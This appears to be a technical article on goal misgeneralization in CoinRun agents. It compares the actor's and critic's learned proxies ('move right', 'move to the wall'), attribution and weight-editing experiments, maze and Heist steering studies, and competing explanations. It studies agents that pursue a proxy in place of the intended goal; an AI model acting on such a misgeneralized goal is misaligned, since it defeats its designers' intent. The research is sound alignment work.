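In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaks around step 35, when the character is just to the left of the wall, where the coin would be in training. The estimate is lower after that, but the character keeps moving right. This is a single episode, but the 950-image comparison supports the pattern, since the average estimate was also much higher at the end than elsewhere.

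The surprise δ from the training algorithm shows why this counts as a mismatch. Suppose the estimate is 0.98 at the wall and 0.80 just beyond it, and there is no coin to collect. With δ = r + γV(next) − V(now) and γ = 0.999, the possible moves score as follows:

- staying at the wall: 0.999 × 0.98 − 0.98 ≈ −0.001
- walking through: 0.999 × 0.80 − 0.98 ≈ −0.18
- stepping back to the wall from beyond it: 0.999 × 0.98 − 0.80 ≈ +0.18

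The actor doesn't stay at the wall or go back after passing through it, whereas an agent that chose its moves by the critic's estimates would.

This is possible because the critic affects the actor only during training. Successful training episodes ended when the character touched the coin, so the agent never got beyond the wall, and walking on there never led to a worse result than the critic had estimated. The critic's high estimate at the wall therefore never trained the actor to stop there. In training, moving right was enough to reach the place where the critic's estimate was highest.

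Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic follows the proxy "move to the wall" and the actor follows the proxy "move right", while the intended goal was to move to the coin. They call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", where "non-robust" means failing in new conditions. They attribute the difference to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on one solution when several fit the training data equally well. They add that such a mismatch could make an agent fail even if its critic had learned the true value function.

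### Other reasons to keep walking

The permeable wall is good evidence that the actor doesn't treat the wall as a destination, but less direct evidence of which cues it does follow. The agent had never seen the space beyond the wall. The best move in most training frames was to the right, so the agent may well move right in an unfamiliar frame, whatever cues the actor normally uses.

Even an actor that relied on the wall might have walked through it. Training could have taught it to move right when the wall was on its right, but not to stand still at the wall, because the episode had ended by then, or to move left when the wall was behind it. Once the actor passes through the permeable wall, the other side of the wall appears in the left half of the image. The later layers of the network were never trained on such images.

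The end wall is unlikely to be the actor's main cue. The image shows only the nearby part of the level, so for most of a run neither the wall nor an ordinary coin is in view, yet the agent still runs right. Something else must produce its moves during that time, probably a general tendency to move right. The wall could at most add to this tendency near the end.

The walk beyond the wall could also be called a habit, meaning a fixed rule of pressing right unless an obstacle requires something else. The agent has no memory, so it can't be continuing because of what it did a moment ago, although the character's momentum may carry it a little way. An agent with the goal of moving right would take the same path through the level as one following this rule. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition is meant to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from such rules, but they computed it only for a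 small grid world.

An agent that heads for the farthest point on the right would also walk through the wall, because the farthest reachable point now lies beyond it. Langosco and colleagues use both descriptions, writing that the actor navigates "as far right as possible" and, a few lines later, that it pursues "move right". The difference is small for an agent that can't see its location, because without a landmark to aim for, it can only get as far right as possible by continuing to move right.

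A modified test could at least avoid the unfamiliar space by continuing ordinary terrain beyond the permeable wall. Once the wall had scrolled out of view, the frames would look like the rest of the game. An actor drawn to the wall would have to turn back while the wall was still visible. If the agent ran on, its behaviour would no longer depend on how the network handles strange images, though it still wouldn't have been trained to turn around.

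### "Get to the end of the level"

In 2021, jbkjr and Langosco described the learned goal as something like "get to the end of the level". In a paper that year, Koch and colleagues wrote that the agent had learned to "reach the far right end of the level". Elsewhere in the same paper, they gave CoinRun as an example of a proxy in the agent's own actions, "move right", which they suspect training favours because it is so simple to carry out.

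The 2021 description, that the agent is trying to get to the end, covers the wall, the location and the direction, so it is the safer summary of what happens on moved-coin levels. Hilton was commenting on those levels, which don't distinguish between the three, when he agreed that this description was best. "Move right" is more specific and makes a prediction that the permeable-wall test could have contradicted. The 2021 description fits the result of that test only if "the end" means wherever the character can go no further, rather than the place that looks like the end of a training level.

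In the published version of their 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues write that the agent's behaviour on moved-coin levels "demonstrates" that it learned to move right, while another version uses "suggests". "Suggests" is the right verb for those levels, because ruling out an agent that stops at the wall requires the permeable wall.

### Why the two outputs might need different information

Research on other games supports the idea that actors and critics tend to learn different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on the Procgen games with separate networks for the actor and the critic. They then compared the information in each network's activations with that in the activations of a single shared network.

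| Information in the activations | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| which action led from one frame to the next | +23% | −48% |
| whether two frames follow each other | −96% | +324% |
| which training level the frame comes from | −20% | +35% |
| the rewards still to come | +37% | +41% |

The actor's network specialised in information about actions, while the critic's specialised in how the game unfolds and in details of particular levels. Both gained information about future reward. Garcin and colleagues attribute the actor's gain to the critic's influence on training, which led the agent to visit situations with more of this information.

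They explain the specialisation with an example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The agent can act well knowing only whether the current part is defective, but to predict its future reward it needs to know how many parts are left. A summary of the situation that is ideal for prediction may therefore not contain enough information to choose the right action. Similarly, in CoinRun the actor needs to know whether there is something to jump over, while the critic needs to know how far away the end is. The end wall is therefore very useful to the critic but nearly useless to the actor.

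*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the features needed to act well are not enough to predict value accurately, so if an actor and critic share layers, a network that predicts value very well probably relies on spurious correlations. Consistent with this, agents trained on more levels generalised better but ended training with larger errors in their value estimates. The argument is mainly about details that identify individual levels. The end wall is at the end of every level, so training on more levels would not discourage the critic from using it.

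The 2022 agent's actor and critic also share their convolutional layers, so the results for separate networks don't directly apply to it. If the critic uses the wall, the shared layers must contain information about it, and the actor could use that information too. But the actor and critic have separate layers above the shared ones, and these can weight the information very differently.

### Why the 2020 critic gave credit to coins

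*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) usually found positive attribution for coins, whereas the 2022 comparison found no significant effect of the coin. Part of this conflict disappears when we compare the same conditions, because the 2020 attributions come from ordinary levels, where the coin is beside the wall. When jbkjr and Langosco ran the same network on moved-coin levels, the coin generally lost its positive attribution, and in the one episode they traced, the estimate changed far more in response to the wall than to the coin. The two networks may well agree when the coin is in the middle of a level.

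The disagreement is about the end of the level, where the 2022 critic's average value estimate was also about the same with and without a coin.

The networks may simply differ. A critic can divide credit between the coin and the wall in many ways without changing its training error, and each study analysed a network with its own architecture and random starting weights. The 2020 network also trained for ten times as many steps. The coin marks where the reward arrives, so that network's critic may have learned from the extra training to use the coin for slightly better forecasts near the end.

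The game versions also differ, since the 2022 agent's images lack the velocity square. The 2020 network's coin feature responded to that square as well as to coins, so some of what looks like credit for coins may be credit for speed.

Finally, the two methods measure different things, and they could disagree even about a single critic. Attribution divides up the estimate for one frame, while the 2022 comparison measures how much the average estimate changes when a coin is present. Let c and w again be the activations of a coin detector and an end-wall detector, each 1 when its object is in view and 0 otherwise, and consider the made-up critic

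F = min(1, w + cw).

Here a coin strengthens the effect of a wall but does nothing on its own, and the estimate F can't rise above 1. For a frame with both objects, integrated gradients increases the coin input c and the wall input w together from 0 to 1. With c = w = α, F equals α + α² until it reaches 1 at α ≈ 0.62. The gradient for the coin is α up to that point and 0 afterwards, so the coin's attribution is the integral of α from 0 to 0.62, which is about 0.19. The wall gets the remaining 0.81.

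| Frame | F | Attribution to coin | Attribution to wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| End wall alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the coin does not change this critic's estimate in any of these frames, so a comparison of averages would show no effect at any stage. Yet the coin gets a positive attribution whenever it is beside the wall. A coin would change the estimate only while the wall detector was partly active. At w = 0.5, for example, the estimate is 0.5 without a coin and 1 with one. Such a brief effect would also be consistent with the false coin in the 2020 network, which appeared next to a wall and raised the estimate for a single step.

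Averages can also hide a coin's effect if the coin raises the estimate in some surroundings and lowers it in others. The two effects can cancel out across a group of images, while attributions for single frames would show both.

Applying both methods to one network would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods. One could erase the coin from frames at the end of original CoinRun levels and measure how far the 2020 critic's estimate falls. If it fell by about as much as the coin's attribution, this critic would be using the coin at the end of a level, and the two networks would probably differ. If the estimate hardly changed, the positive attribution would be compatible with the 2022 result, and the 2020 critic might depend on the wall as much as the later one.

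## Interventions on features in CoinRun, Maze and Heist agents

Attribution calculates how much each feature contributed to an output without changing the network. Hilton and colleagues also tested some of the 2020 network's features more directly. They edited the weights so that later layers could no longer use a feature, then let the agent play and counted its deaths by cause. With the buzzsaw feature blocked, buzzsaws killed the agent about 34 times as often. They published edits for two kinds of hazard, but none for the coin.

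### Why changing a feature is stronger evidence

If an agent uses a feature to choose its moves, changing the feature should change how it plays. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this on an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. The researchers found the directions in the network's activations that indicate whether the agent will step on a square. When they added the direction for "never steps here" at squares on the agent's usual short route, the agent took a longer one.

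A test like this measures what the agent does, so it tests the actor, whereas the published CoinRun attributions are mainly for the critic. It can also separate cues that attribution can't. For both of the made-up critics from earlier, c + w and 2cw, where c stands for the coin and w for the end wall, attribution gives the coin a share of 1 in a frame with both objects. Setting c to 0 and leaving w at 1 lowers c + w from 2 to 1, but lowers 2cw from 2 to 0.

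Interventions can also mislead, because almost any crude change to a network makes it play worse. A drop in performance therefore doesn't show what the feature was for. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, addresses this by checking whether setting selected features to zero lowers the robot's success rate more than setting randomly chosen active features to zero. Hilton and colleagues instead sorted the agent's failures by cause. Making the agent blind to buzzsaws should increase deaths from buzzsaws but not from enemies, while general damage to the network should increase both.

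### Removing a direction from the weights

Hilton and colleagues edited layer 3a, the convolutional layer after 2b. Each filter in 3a covers a 5 by 5 window and has 32 weights at each of the 25 positions, one for each channel of 2b. If a is the vector of 32 activations at one position and w is the vector of the filter's weights there, that position adds w·a to the filter's sum.

Let v be the direction to remove. Hilton and colleagues took theirs from NMF applied to attributions. Any a is the sum of a multiple of v and a remainder at right angles to v. The multiple is v·a/|v|², so the remainder is

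a − v(v·a)/|v|² = Pa, where P = I − vvᵀ/|v|².

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and vvᵀ is the matrix with vᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. Multiplying v by P gives v − v = 0, and P leaves any vector at right angles to v unchanged.

The filter should receive Pa instead of a. Since P is symmetric,

w·(Pa) = (Pw)·a,

so nobody has to alter the activations during play. Replacing w with Pw once, for every filter and every position in its window, removes v from everything the layer receives.

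Here is the calculation for the toy layer with three channels, where the coin direction was v = (2, 1, 0). |v|² is 5, and the rows of P are (0.2, −0.4, 0), (−0.4, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A coin next to a buzzsaw gave the activations a = (4, 2, 3), so

Pa = (0.8 − 0.8, −1.6 + 1.6, 3) = (0, 0, 3),

which is exactly what a buzzsaw alone would give. Now take a filter with the weights w = (1, 1, −2). Its original response to a is 4 + 2 − 6 = 0. The edited weights are Pw = (−0.2, 0.4, −2), and the new response is −0.8 + 0.8 − 6 = −6. The original filter would also give −6 for a buzzsaw alone.

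The edit removes an object completely only if its activations are an exact multiple of v. If a partly hidden coin produced activations of (4, 1, 0), the edited layer would still receive (0.4, −0.8, 0), which is about a fifth as long as the original vector.

In the 2020 network, each direction is close to a single channel. If a direction is exactly one channel, P is the identity matrix with a single 1 changed to 0, and the edit zeroes the 800 weights applied to that channel (25 positions times 32 filters), out of the layer's 25,600. The pooling step between 2b and 3a makes little difference because it treats each channel separately.

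The edit works well here because the network has no residual connections, so everything that leaves layer 2b passes through the edited weights. In the 2022 agent, a feature could bypass an edited layer inside a residual block.

### Failures over 10,000 levels

Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw direction from one copy of the network and the direction for enemies moving left from another. They ran each copy on 10,000 levels. They also ran the original network on levels with invisible buzzsaws, which could still kill the character. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

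| | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the number of levels lost to buzzsaws from 37 to 1,276, while losses from other causes hardly changed. This specific effect is strong evidence that the label "buzzsaw" correctly describes what the feature does for the agent, which the dataset examples alone could not establish.

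Removing the feature direction for left-moving enemies increased the number of levels the agent failed because of those enemies from 16 to 469. Failures caused by right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 levels to 97, too large an increase to be chance. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can turn around, so some of these enemies had probably been moving left when the agent should have reacted. The feature direction may also respond slightly to right-moving enemies, and the counts don't show which explanation is correct.

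The extra deaths also show that the actor was using the same features as the critic. Hilton and colleagues chose the directions for their effect on the critic's value estimate, but only the actor chooses moves.

The same may not be true of the coin. Training pushed the actor to use the buzzsaw feature because the agent has to change its action when a buzzsaw is ahead. A coin beside the end wall requires no such change, because the agent is already making the right move.

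### The buzzsaws that the edited agent still avoided

With the edit, the agent lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws. The original network lost only 32.20% even when the buzzsaws were invisible, because some levels have few buzzsaws or none, and an agent can get past one by luck. The edit produced about 39% of the increase in failures that invisibility did.

Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the procedure, but could not get beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities. They presumably looked for a new buzzsaw direction in the edited network each time, since Pa has no component along v and projecting out the same direction again would change nothing.

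They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. One candidate is the "buzzsaw or platform" feature. Removing it would probably make the agent worse at landing on platforms, which might explain why they could not blind the agent to buzzsaws any further without side effects. The remaining information could also be spread thinly over many channels. They report no test with invisible enemies, so we don't know how blind the other edited network was to enemies.

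A sparse autoencoder might find some of the remaining detectors. This is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few of them at a time. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains the idea for networks that control robots. Such a network represents more quantities than a layer has channels, so each channel mixes parts of several quantities. The autoencoder has more directions than the layer has channels, which leaves room for each quantity to get its own. In a common version, training minimises

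|a − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ |fᵢ|,

where a is the list of activations at a position, dᵢ are the directions and fᵢ are their strengths at that position. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding a. The second penalises using many directions at once, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active.

Hilton and colleagues used NMF to compress 32 channels into 16 or fewer directions, so a minor buzzsaw detector could easily share a direction with another feature. A sparse autoencoder with 128 directions would have room to separate them. But it might not help much, since autoencoders trained on the similarly small Sokoban network yielded no interpretable features beyond those already in single channels.

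The agent may have more than one detector for coins too. If removing the coin direction did not change its behavior, the agent might be ignoring coins or using another detector. Telling these apart would require comparing the edit with making the coin invisible, as was done for buzzsaws.

### No published edit of the coin feature

Hilton and colleagues include the weights of the edited networks in their supplementary material, but they describe only the two hazard edits. Later work on CoinRun agents does not appear to have added a coin edit. None of the studies by jbkjr and Langosco, by Langosco and colleagues, or by Pandev reports removing or strengthening a coin feature and then watching the agent play.

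The coin edit would be as easy to make as the buzzsaw edit, but its effect would be harder to see. On ordinary levels, an agent that couldn't detect the coin would probably still run into it while moving right. On moved-coin levels, Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent collected about 59% of the coins, mostly by accident. At that rate, if the original and edited networks each played 10,000 levels, sampling error alone could produce a difference of up to about 1.4 percentage points, compared with the increase of more than 12 points in failures from the buzzsaw edit.

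The effect on play may also be very small. Shah and colleagues found that their agents did about equally well whether the coin was visible or invisible, and making the coin invisible removes it at least as thoroughly as an edit could. If the 2020 network is similar, deleting its coin feature would hardly change where the agent goes. It could still change the value estimate, which one can measure on single frames even if the agent's play stays the same.

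The coin feature also responds to one of the velocity squares, so the edit that removes coins would also remove part of the agent's information about its own speed. The agent might then misjudge its jumps and collect fewer coins because it died more often. Setting the channel's activations to zero only around the coin during play, instead of editing the weights, could avoid this.

### A recurrent agent with swapped features

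*Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a set of slides by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, presented by Lee Sharkey, describes a recurrent CoinRun agent. The agent's memory is a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that it carries from one step to the next. The researchers trained a second network to simulate the game with the agent inside it. Because this simulator is differentiable, they could calculate how earlier events affect later actions, which they could not do with the game's own program.

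*Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft that appears to come from the same project, describes an intervention on such an agent. The researchers looked for directions in the agent's hidden state that correspond to things in the game. Whenever the hidden state was about to move in the buzzsaw direction, they moved it in the box direction instead. The draft reports that the agent, which can safely land on boxes, then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often.

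A swap can be a more specific test than a deletion, because it predicts a particular mistake. An agent that fails to detect a buzzsaw may run into it, but one that detects a box in its place should sometimes try to land on it. The draft has only a "TODO" where the statistics should be, so we don't know how large the effect was or whether other kinds of death also increased.

The draft also reports that the agent fell into chasms more often after the researchers replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for a plain chasm. The researchers attribute this to the agent expecting to land on an island, but that explanation would fit the opposite replacement better. The draft gives no numbers for this result either, and it describes no replacement involving the coin.

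### Redirecting an agent in Maze

Researchers have edited goal-related features in two other Procgen games. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The agent is a mouse, and during training its cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right corner. It reached the cheese about 71% of the time in mazes where the two routes diverge.

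They found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network track the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The mouse's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to +5.5, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. The geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct route to the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese, just as the 2020 network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

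Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, and the mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese. Adding the difference to activations that already contained it had no effect. A coin experiment should therefore test removing the coin signal, strengthening it, and creating it where there is no coin.

Betley's follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where some channels correspond to directions of movement. When channel 121 is highly active, the mouse nearly always goes up, which leads to the cheese in training mazes. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, at a sample of forks where the channel was highly active, the mouse went up 95% of the time, although up led to the cheese in only 39% of cases. Betley suggests that many such components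 push the mouse toward different moves and that the final layers add up their effects.

Betley then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, and the mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. The channel therefore affects where the mouse goes, but zeroing it may not have made the mouse more attracted to the cheese. A mouse that starts at the bottom left and goes up less often will reach the bottom right more often anyway.

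If CoinRun agents work in a similar way, a moved coin might weakly attract them, with the effect hidden by a much stronger tendency to move right. One could test this by weakening that tendency and checking whether the agent starts turning towards coins. But Mini and colleagues' agent had seen cheese in 25 different squares, so training rewarded it for locating the cheese, whereas the CoinRun agents had only seen coins at the end wall. The closest equivalents are maze agents trained with the cheese in a single corner square or a 2 by 2 region, which Mini and colleagues report did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 region.

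### Shared channels in Heist

In Heist, the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to open locks on the way to a gem. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a 2026 master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, studies a network with five convolutional layers, modelled on the one Hilton and colleagues used. The same channels in the later convolutional layers responded to all the keys and the gem, at different strengths.

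In a test maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key first 94% of the time. When they set the activations to zero in every arm of the maze but one, the agent always went to the remaining arm, whatever objects were in the others.

The researchers suspected that sparse autoencoders would separate the shared channels into one direction per object. They trained five autoencoders for each of two layers, with four times as many directions as channels, but objects still shared directions. A single direction could redirect the agent to different objects, depending on how strongly it was activated. Most of these edits needed activations far above the normal range, so they may not reflect how the network usually chooses a target.

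If adding the same number to every channel can change which key an agent collects, a CoinRun agent that turns towards a coin after an edit may not be responding to the coin signal. This suggests trying several strengths of the coin signal and, as a control, making equally large changes to other channels.

The 2020 network may not share channels in this way, because its layer 2b has nearly separate channels for coins, buzzsaws and enemies. CoinRun also has only one thing to collect, so the agent never has to choose between targets. But the Heist network had channels for particular objects in its first layer too, and the sharing occurred in later layers. The later layers of the 2020 network, which respond to mixtures of objects, could also share channels.

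Redirecting an agent may fail. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes attempts to do this in Craftax, a game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft. The researchers used probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, to find where the network represents intermediate goals, but had little success changing the agent's goals that way. They had more success retraining a small number of weights that determined which rewards the agent pursued.

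## Why detecting the coin does not amount to pursuing it

The statement that a CoinRun agent "detects the coin" can cover four different claims, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The network carries information about the coin.
2. The critic uses this information to forecast reward.
3. The actor uses it to choose moves.
4. The actor steers towards the coin wherever the coin lies.

The list is not a strict ladder, because an actor could use the coin even if the critic ignored it. An actor could also use the coin without steering towards it, for example by jumping less when a coin is in view. Each claim needs its own evidence:

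| Claim | What would support it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The network carries information about the coin | Reading the coin's presence from the activations in frames that show the coin without the end wall, and the reverse | Reading it only on ordinary levels, where the wall would do as well |
| The critic uses it | The value estimate changes when only the coin signal changes | Positive attribution to a coin beside the end wall |
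| The actor uses it | The action probabilities change when only the coin signal changes | A change in the value estimate |
| The actor steers towards the coin | The agent's path follows the coin to new places, even when that means turning back | A high rate of collecting coins |

### Information that a network carries but does not use

Researchers usually test whether a network carries some information by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads that information from the activations. The coin feature in the 2020 network is much like a ready-made probe, since on ordinary levels its activation is a good indicator of whether a coin is in view.

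*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives three reasons why an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. The probe may respond to something correlated with its target. For example, a coin probe trained on ordinary levels could respond to the end wall. Later layers may also never use the information, so a correct coin signal in layer 2b could have no effect on the actor. Finally, a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

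*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), for example, studied vision transformers trained to count objects in images. These networks split an image into patches called tokens. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. So a weak probe result doesn't show that a layer is unimportant, either.

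Networks can differ in how much they use the information they encode. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examined four language models for the relation between a concept and the broader one it belongs to. The relation was readable in all four, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions that encoded it often had only a weak effect on the words the model predicted. Two CoinRun agents could likewise encode the coin equally clearly but differ greatly in how much they use that signal.

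The usual remedy is to intervene on the activations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) recommends choosing a probe's settings by how well interventions along its direction work, rather than by the probe's accuracy. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that an intervention should be complete and selective, meaning that it removes all of the targeted information and leaves everything else unchanged. By this standard, the buzzsaw edit by Hilton and colleagues was selective but far from complete, and nobody appears to have published even an incomplete edit for the coin.

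In one group of agents, the coin information may not reach the actor's last layers. To find out how well an agent could do if it asked an expert for help at the right moments, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on moved-coin levels. At every step, each helper decided whether the ordinary agent or the expert would choose the move. The helper that received the game image called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the activations from the agent's penultimate layer, just before the action scores, called the expert in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

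The conclusion that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin is plausible for the penultimate layer, but the experiment can't quite establish it. A helper that does well by detecting ledges may leave the coin information unused, just as an actor might. An earlier layer could also detect coins even if the penultimate one doesn't. Probing every layer for the coin would show where the information disappears, if it does.

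### Why training can produce a coin detector but no coin-seeking

Any sign that the reward is near helps the critic forecast it, and the coin is a good sign because it marks exactly where the reward arrives. When a forecast is wrong, training adjusts the critic's own weights and the layers it shares with the actor. A coin detector can therefore form in layer 2b even if the actor never uses it.

The actor has much less to gain from detecting the coin than the critic does, because on an ordinary level, moving right and getting past the obstacles leads to the coin anyway. Garcin and colleagues call a representation optimal if it allows the best achievable performance while distinguishing as few situations as possible. By this definition, the actor needs to distinguish two situations only if they require different actions. Two CoinRun frames that both require a move to the right can therefore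 count as the same situation for the actor, even if only one contains a coin. The critic needs to distinguish them if the expected reward differs.

A real network never compresses its input this far, so it may well keep coin information that the actor doesn't need. But the actor's objective gives it no reason to use that information to pursue the coin.

Garcin and colleagues looked for signs that the critic passes information to the actor through the advantages, the scores that determine which actions training reinforces. They studied agents whose actor and critic had separate networks, and the actor's network did not extract a significantly larger fraction of the available information about future reward. In the CoinRun agents, the actor and critic share layers, so the actor already has access to whatever the critic's features detect. But training never reinforces turning back towards a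 coin, because the episode ends before a coin can be behind the character.

### A toy policy-gradient calculation

The following example is an illustration, much simpler than PPO and not a measurement from any network. Suppose the actor can only choose between left and right, and the probability of moving right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + u·x_ahead + v·x_behind.

The input x_ahead is 1 when a coin is in view to the right of the character and 0 otherwise, and x_behind is the same for a coin to the left. The weight b represents a general tendency to move right. To steer towards coins in both directions, the actor needs a v negative enough to outweigh b.

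A policy-gradient step changes each weight in proportion to two things: the advantage of the action the agent took, and how strongly the weight affects the log-probability of that action. For a weight with input x, averaging over both actions gives a change proportional to

p(1 − p)(A_right − A_left)·x.

In training, moving right is always better, so let A_right − A_left be 1 in every frame. The input to b is always 1, so b grows in every frame. The weight u grows only when a coin is ahead. Since x_behind is always 0, v never changes.

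Start with all three weights at 0, let a coin be in view in 10% of frames, and take many small steps. By the time b has reached 4, u is about 0.35 and v is still 0:

| Frame | z | Probability of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| No coin | 4 | 98.2% |
| Coin ahead | 4.35 | 98.7% |
| Coin behind | 4 | 98.2% |

This actor does use the coin, because a coin ahead makes it slightly more likely to move right. But it walks away from a coin behind it, because training has strengthened moving right rather than moving towards the coin. The coin's weight, u, also stays small. Every frame updates b, which soon makes moving right almost certain, so the factor p(1 − p) falls close to 0 and u receives only small updates.

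If the actor received only a signal that a coin was somewhere in view, u and v would be the same weight. A coin behind the character would then make the actor even more likely to move right, away from the coin.

Detecting the coin would not amount to pursuing it even if the critic assigned high value to coins. When a coin comes into view, the value estimate rises, and training reinforces the action that brought the coin into view. On an ordinary level, that action is a move to the right.

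If no training coins are moved, no amount of training changes v, but moving a few of them does. An agent that has run past a coin may now see it on the left, where going back is the better move. A_right − A_left is then negative, so v falls, and once it is below −4 the agent is more likely to turn around than to keep going. This may help explain why Langosco and colleagues saw such a large improvement from moving the coin in only 2% of training levels. In a real network, v would start at a small random value instead of 0, and the agent would need to move left several times in a row before it received any reward for turning back.

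### Competing descriptions of what the agent learned

Koch and colleagues described the agent as having learned the goal of reaching the end of the level, and Hilton agreed that this best describes its behaviour on moved-coin levels. The main argument for this description is that it is short but predicts much of what the agent does, which is to cross terrain it has never seen and keep ending up in the same kind of place. Shah and colleagues consider behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, whatever is happening inside the network.

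A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests why training might favour this goal. "Go to the end of the level" probably takes fewer parameters to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". That leaves more parameters free, so more versions of the network would implement the simpler goal, and training would be more likely to find one. The post presents this as a guess and proposes experiments that were not run for lack of time. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. The toy calculation fits this suggestion, since b grows fastest and leaves little training signal for the coin's weight.

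Simplicity counts even more in favour of describing the behaviour as a habit of moving right, with no target. The toy actor has such a habit, since b doesn't represent the end of the level or any other place. A habit also explains why the 2022 agent walked through the permeable end wall. According to the post, a habit of moving right and a goal of reaching the end would produce different behaviour if the agent didn't start at the left edge or if the level didn't end at the right edge.

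Langosco and colleagues' formal test for telling goals from fixed rules worked well in their grid world, where a rule could choose a move only from the type of square directly in front of the agent. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent. CoinRun would be harder because simple rules do much better there, as the blind agents' success showed.

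Proponents of shard theory expect training to produce several tendencies that depend on the situation, called shards, instead of a single goal. A CoinRun agent might have a strong pull to the right, another towards a tall wall when one is in view, and a weak one towards coins. The maze agents fit this theory well, since they sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In CoinRun, a weak pull towards coins could easily go unnoticed if the pull to the right nearly always outweighs it.

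Another account attributes the failure to causal confusion. Moving right leads to the coin, and the coin brings the reward, but an agent may learn that moving right brings the reward directly, because this fits every episode on ordinary levels equally well. A related view is that reward reinforces whatever behaviour preceded it. This includes both "move towards the coin" and "always move right", so learning the second is unsurprising.

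Both versions make the failure unsurprising without assuming that the network contains a goal or plans ahead. But they are compatible with a goal of reaching the end, a habit or a mixture of tendencies, so they don't predict what the agent will do in a new kind of level. The selection view also doesn't predict which behaviour will prevail. Causal confusion applies more naturally to the critic, which makes forecasts, than to the actor, which may have no model of the game to be confused about. The 2022 critic does look causally confused, because it gave high estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there.

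### The detour test

The shard theory researchers proposed testing whether an agent is attracted to coins by offering it one that it can get only by going out of its way. If the agent makes the detour, and does so more often when the coin is closer, the coin must attract it to some degree. If it never makes even the shortest detour, the coin probably doesn't attract it. They planned experiments of this kind on CoinRun but decided to switch to text adventures, where they expected to learn more.

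Armstrong and colleagues showed the standard agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. This in effect tested whether the agent would make a detour for the coin. It had almost nothing to lose by going back, but it stayed at the wall. This is evidence against even a weak tendency to pursue coins, at least those on its left.

Their own agent passes the same test, going back for the coin in the situation where the standard agent got stuck. It had proposed two candidate reward functions, roughly "get the coin" and "go right", and could ask a person which was correct. It then trained on moved-coin levels for 100,000 steps with its estimated coin reward. After this training, it collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent and 65.42% for a version trained on the average of the two candidates. An agent that pursues both goals can therefore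 score only about six points more than one that seems to ignore the coin, so detours are more informative than collection rates.

The 100,000 steps are 1/2,000 of the standard agent's training. Shah and colleagues count a network as capable of a task if brief further training lets it do the task well. By that standard, CoinRun agents probably have most of the skills they need to fetch a moved coin. The comparison isn't exact, because Armstrong and colleagues' agent also received the previous image and its own last action.

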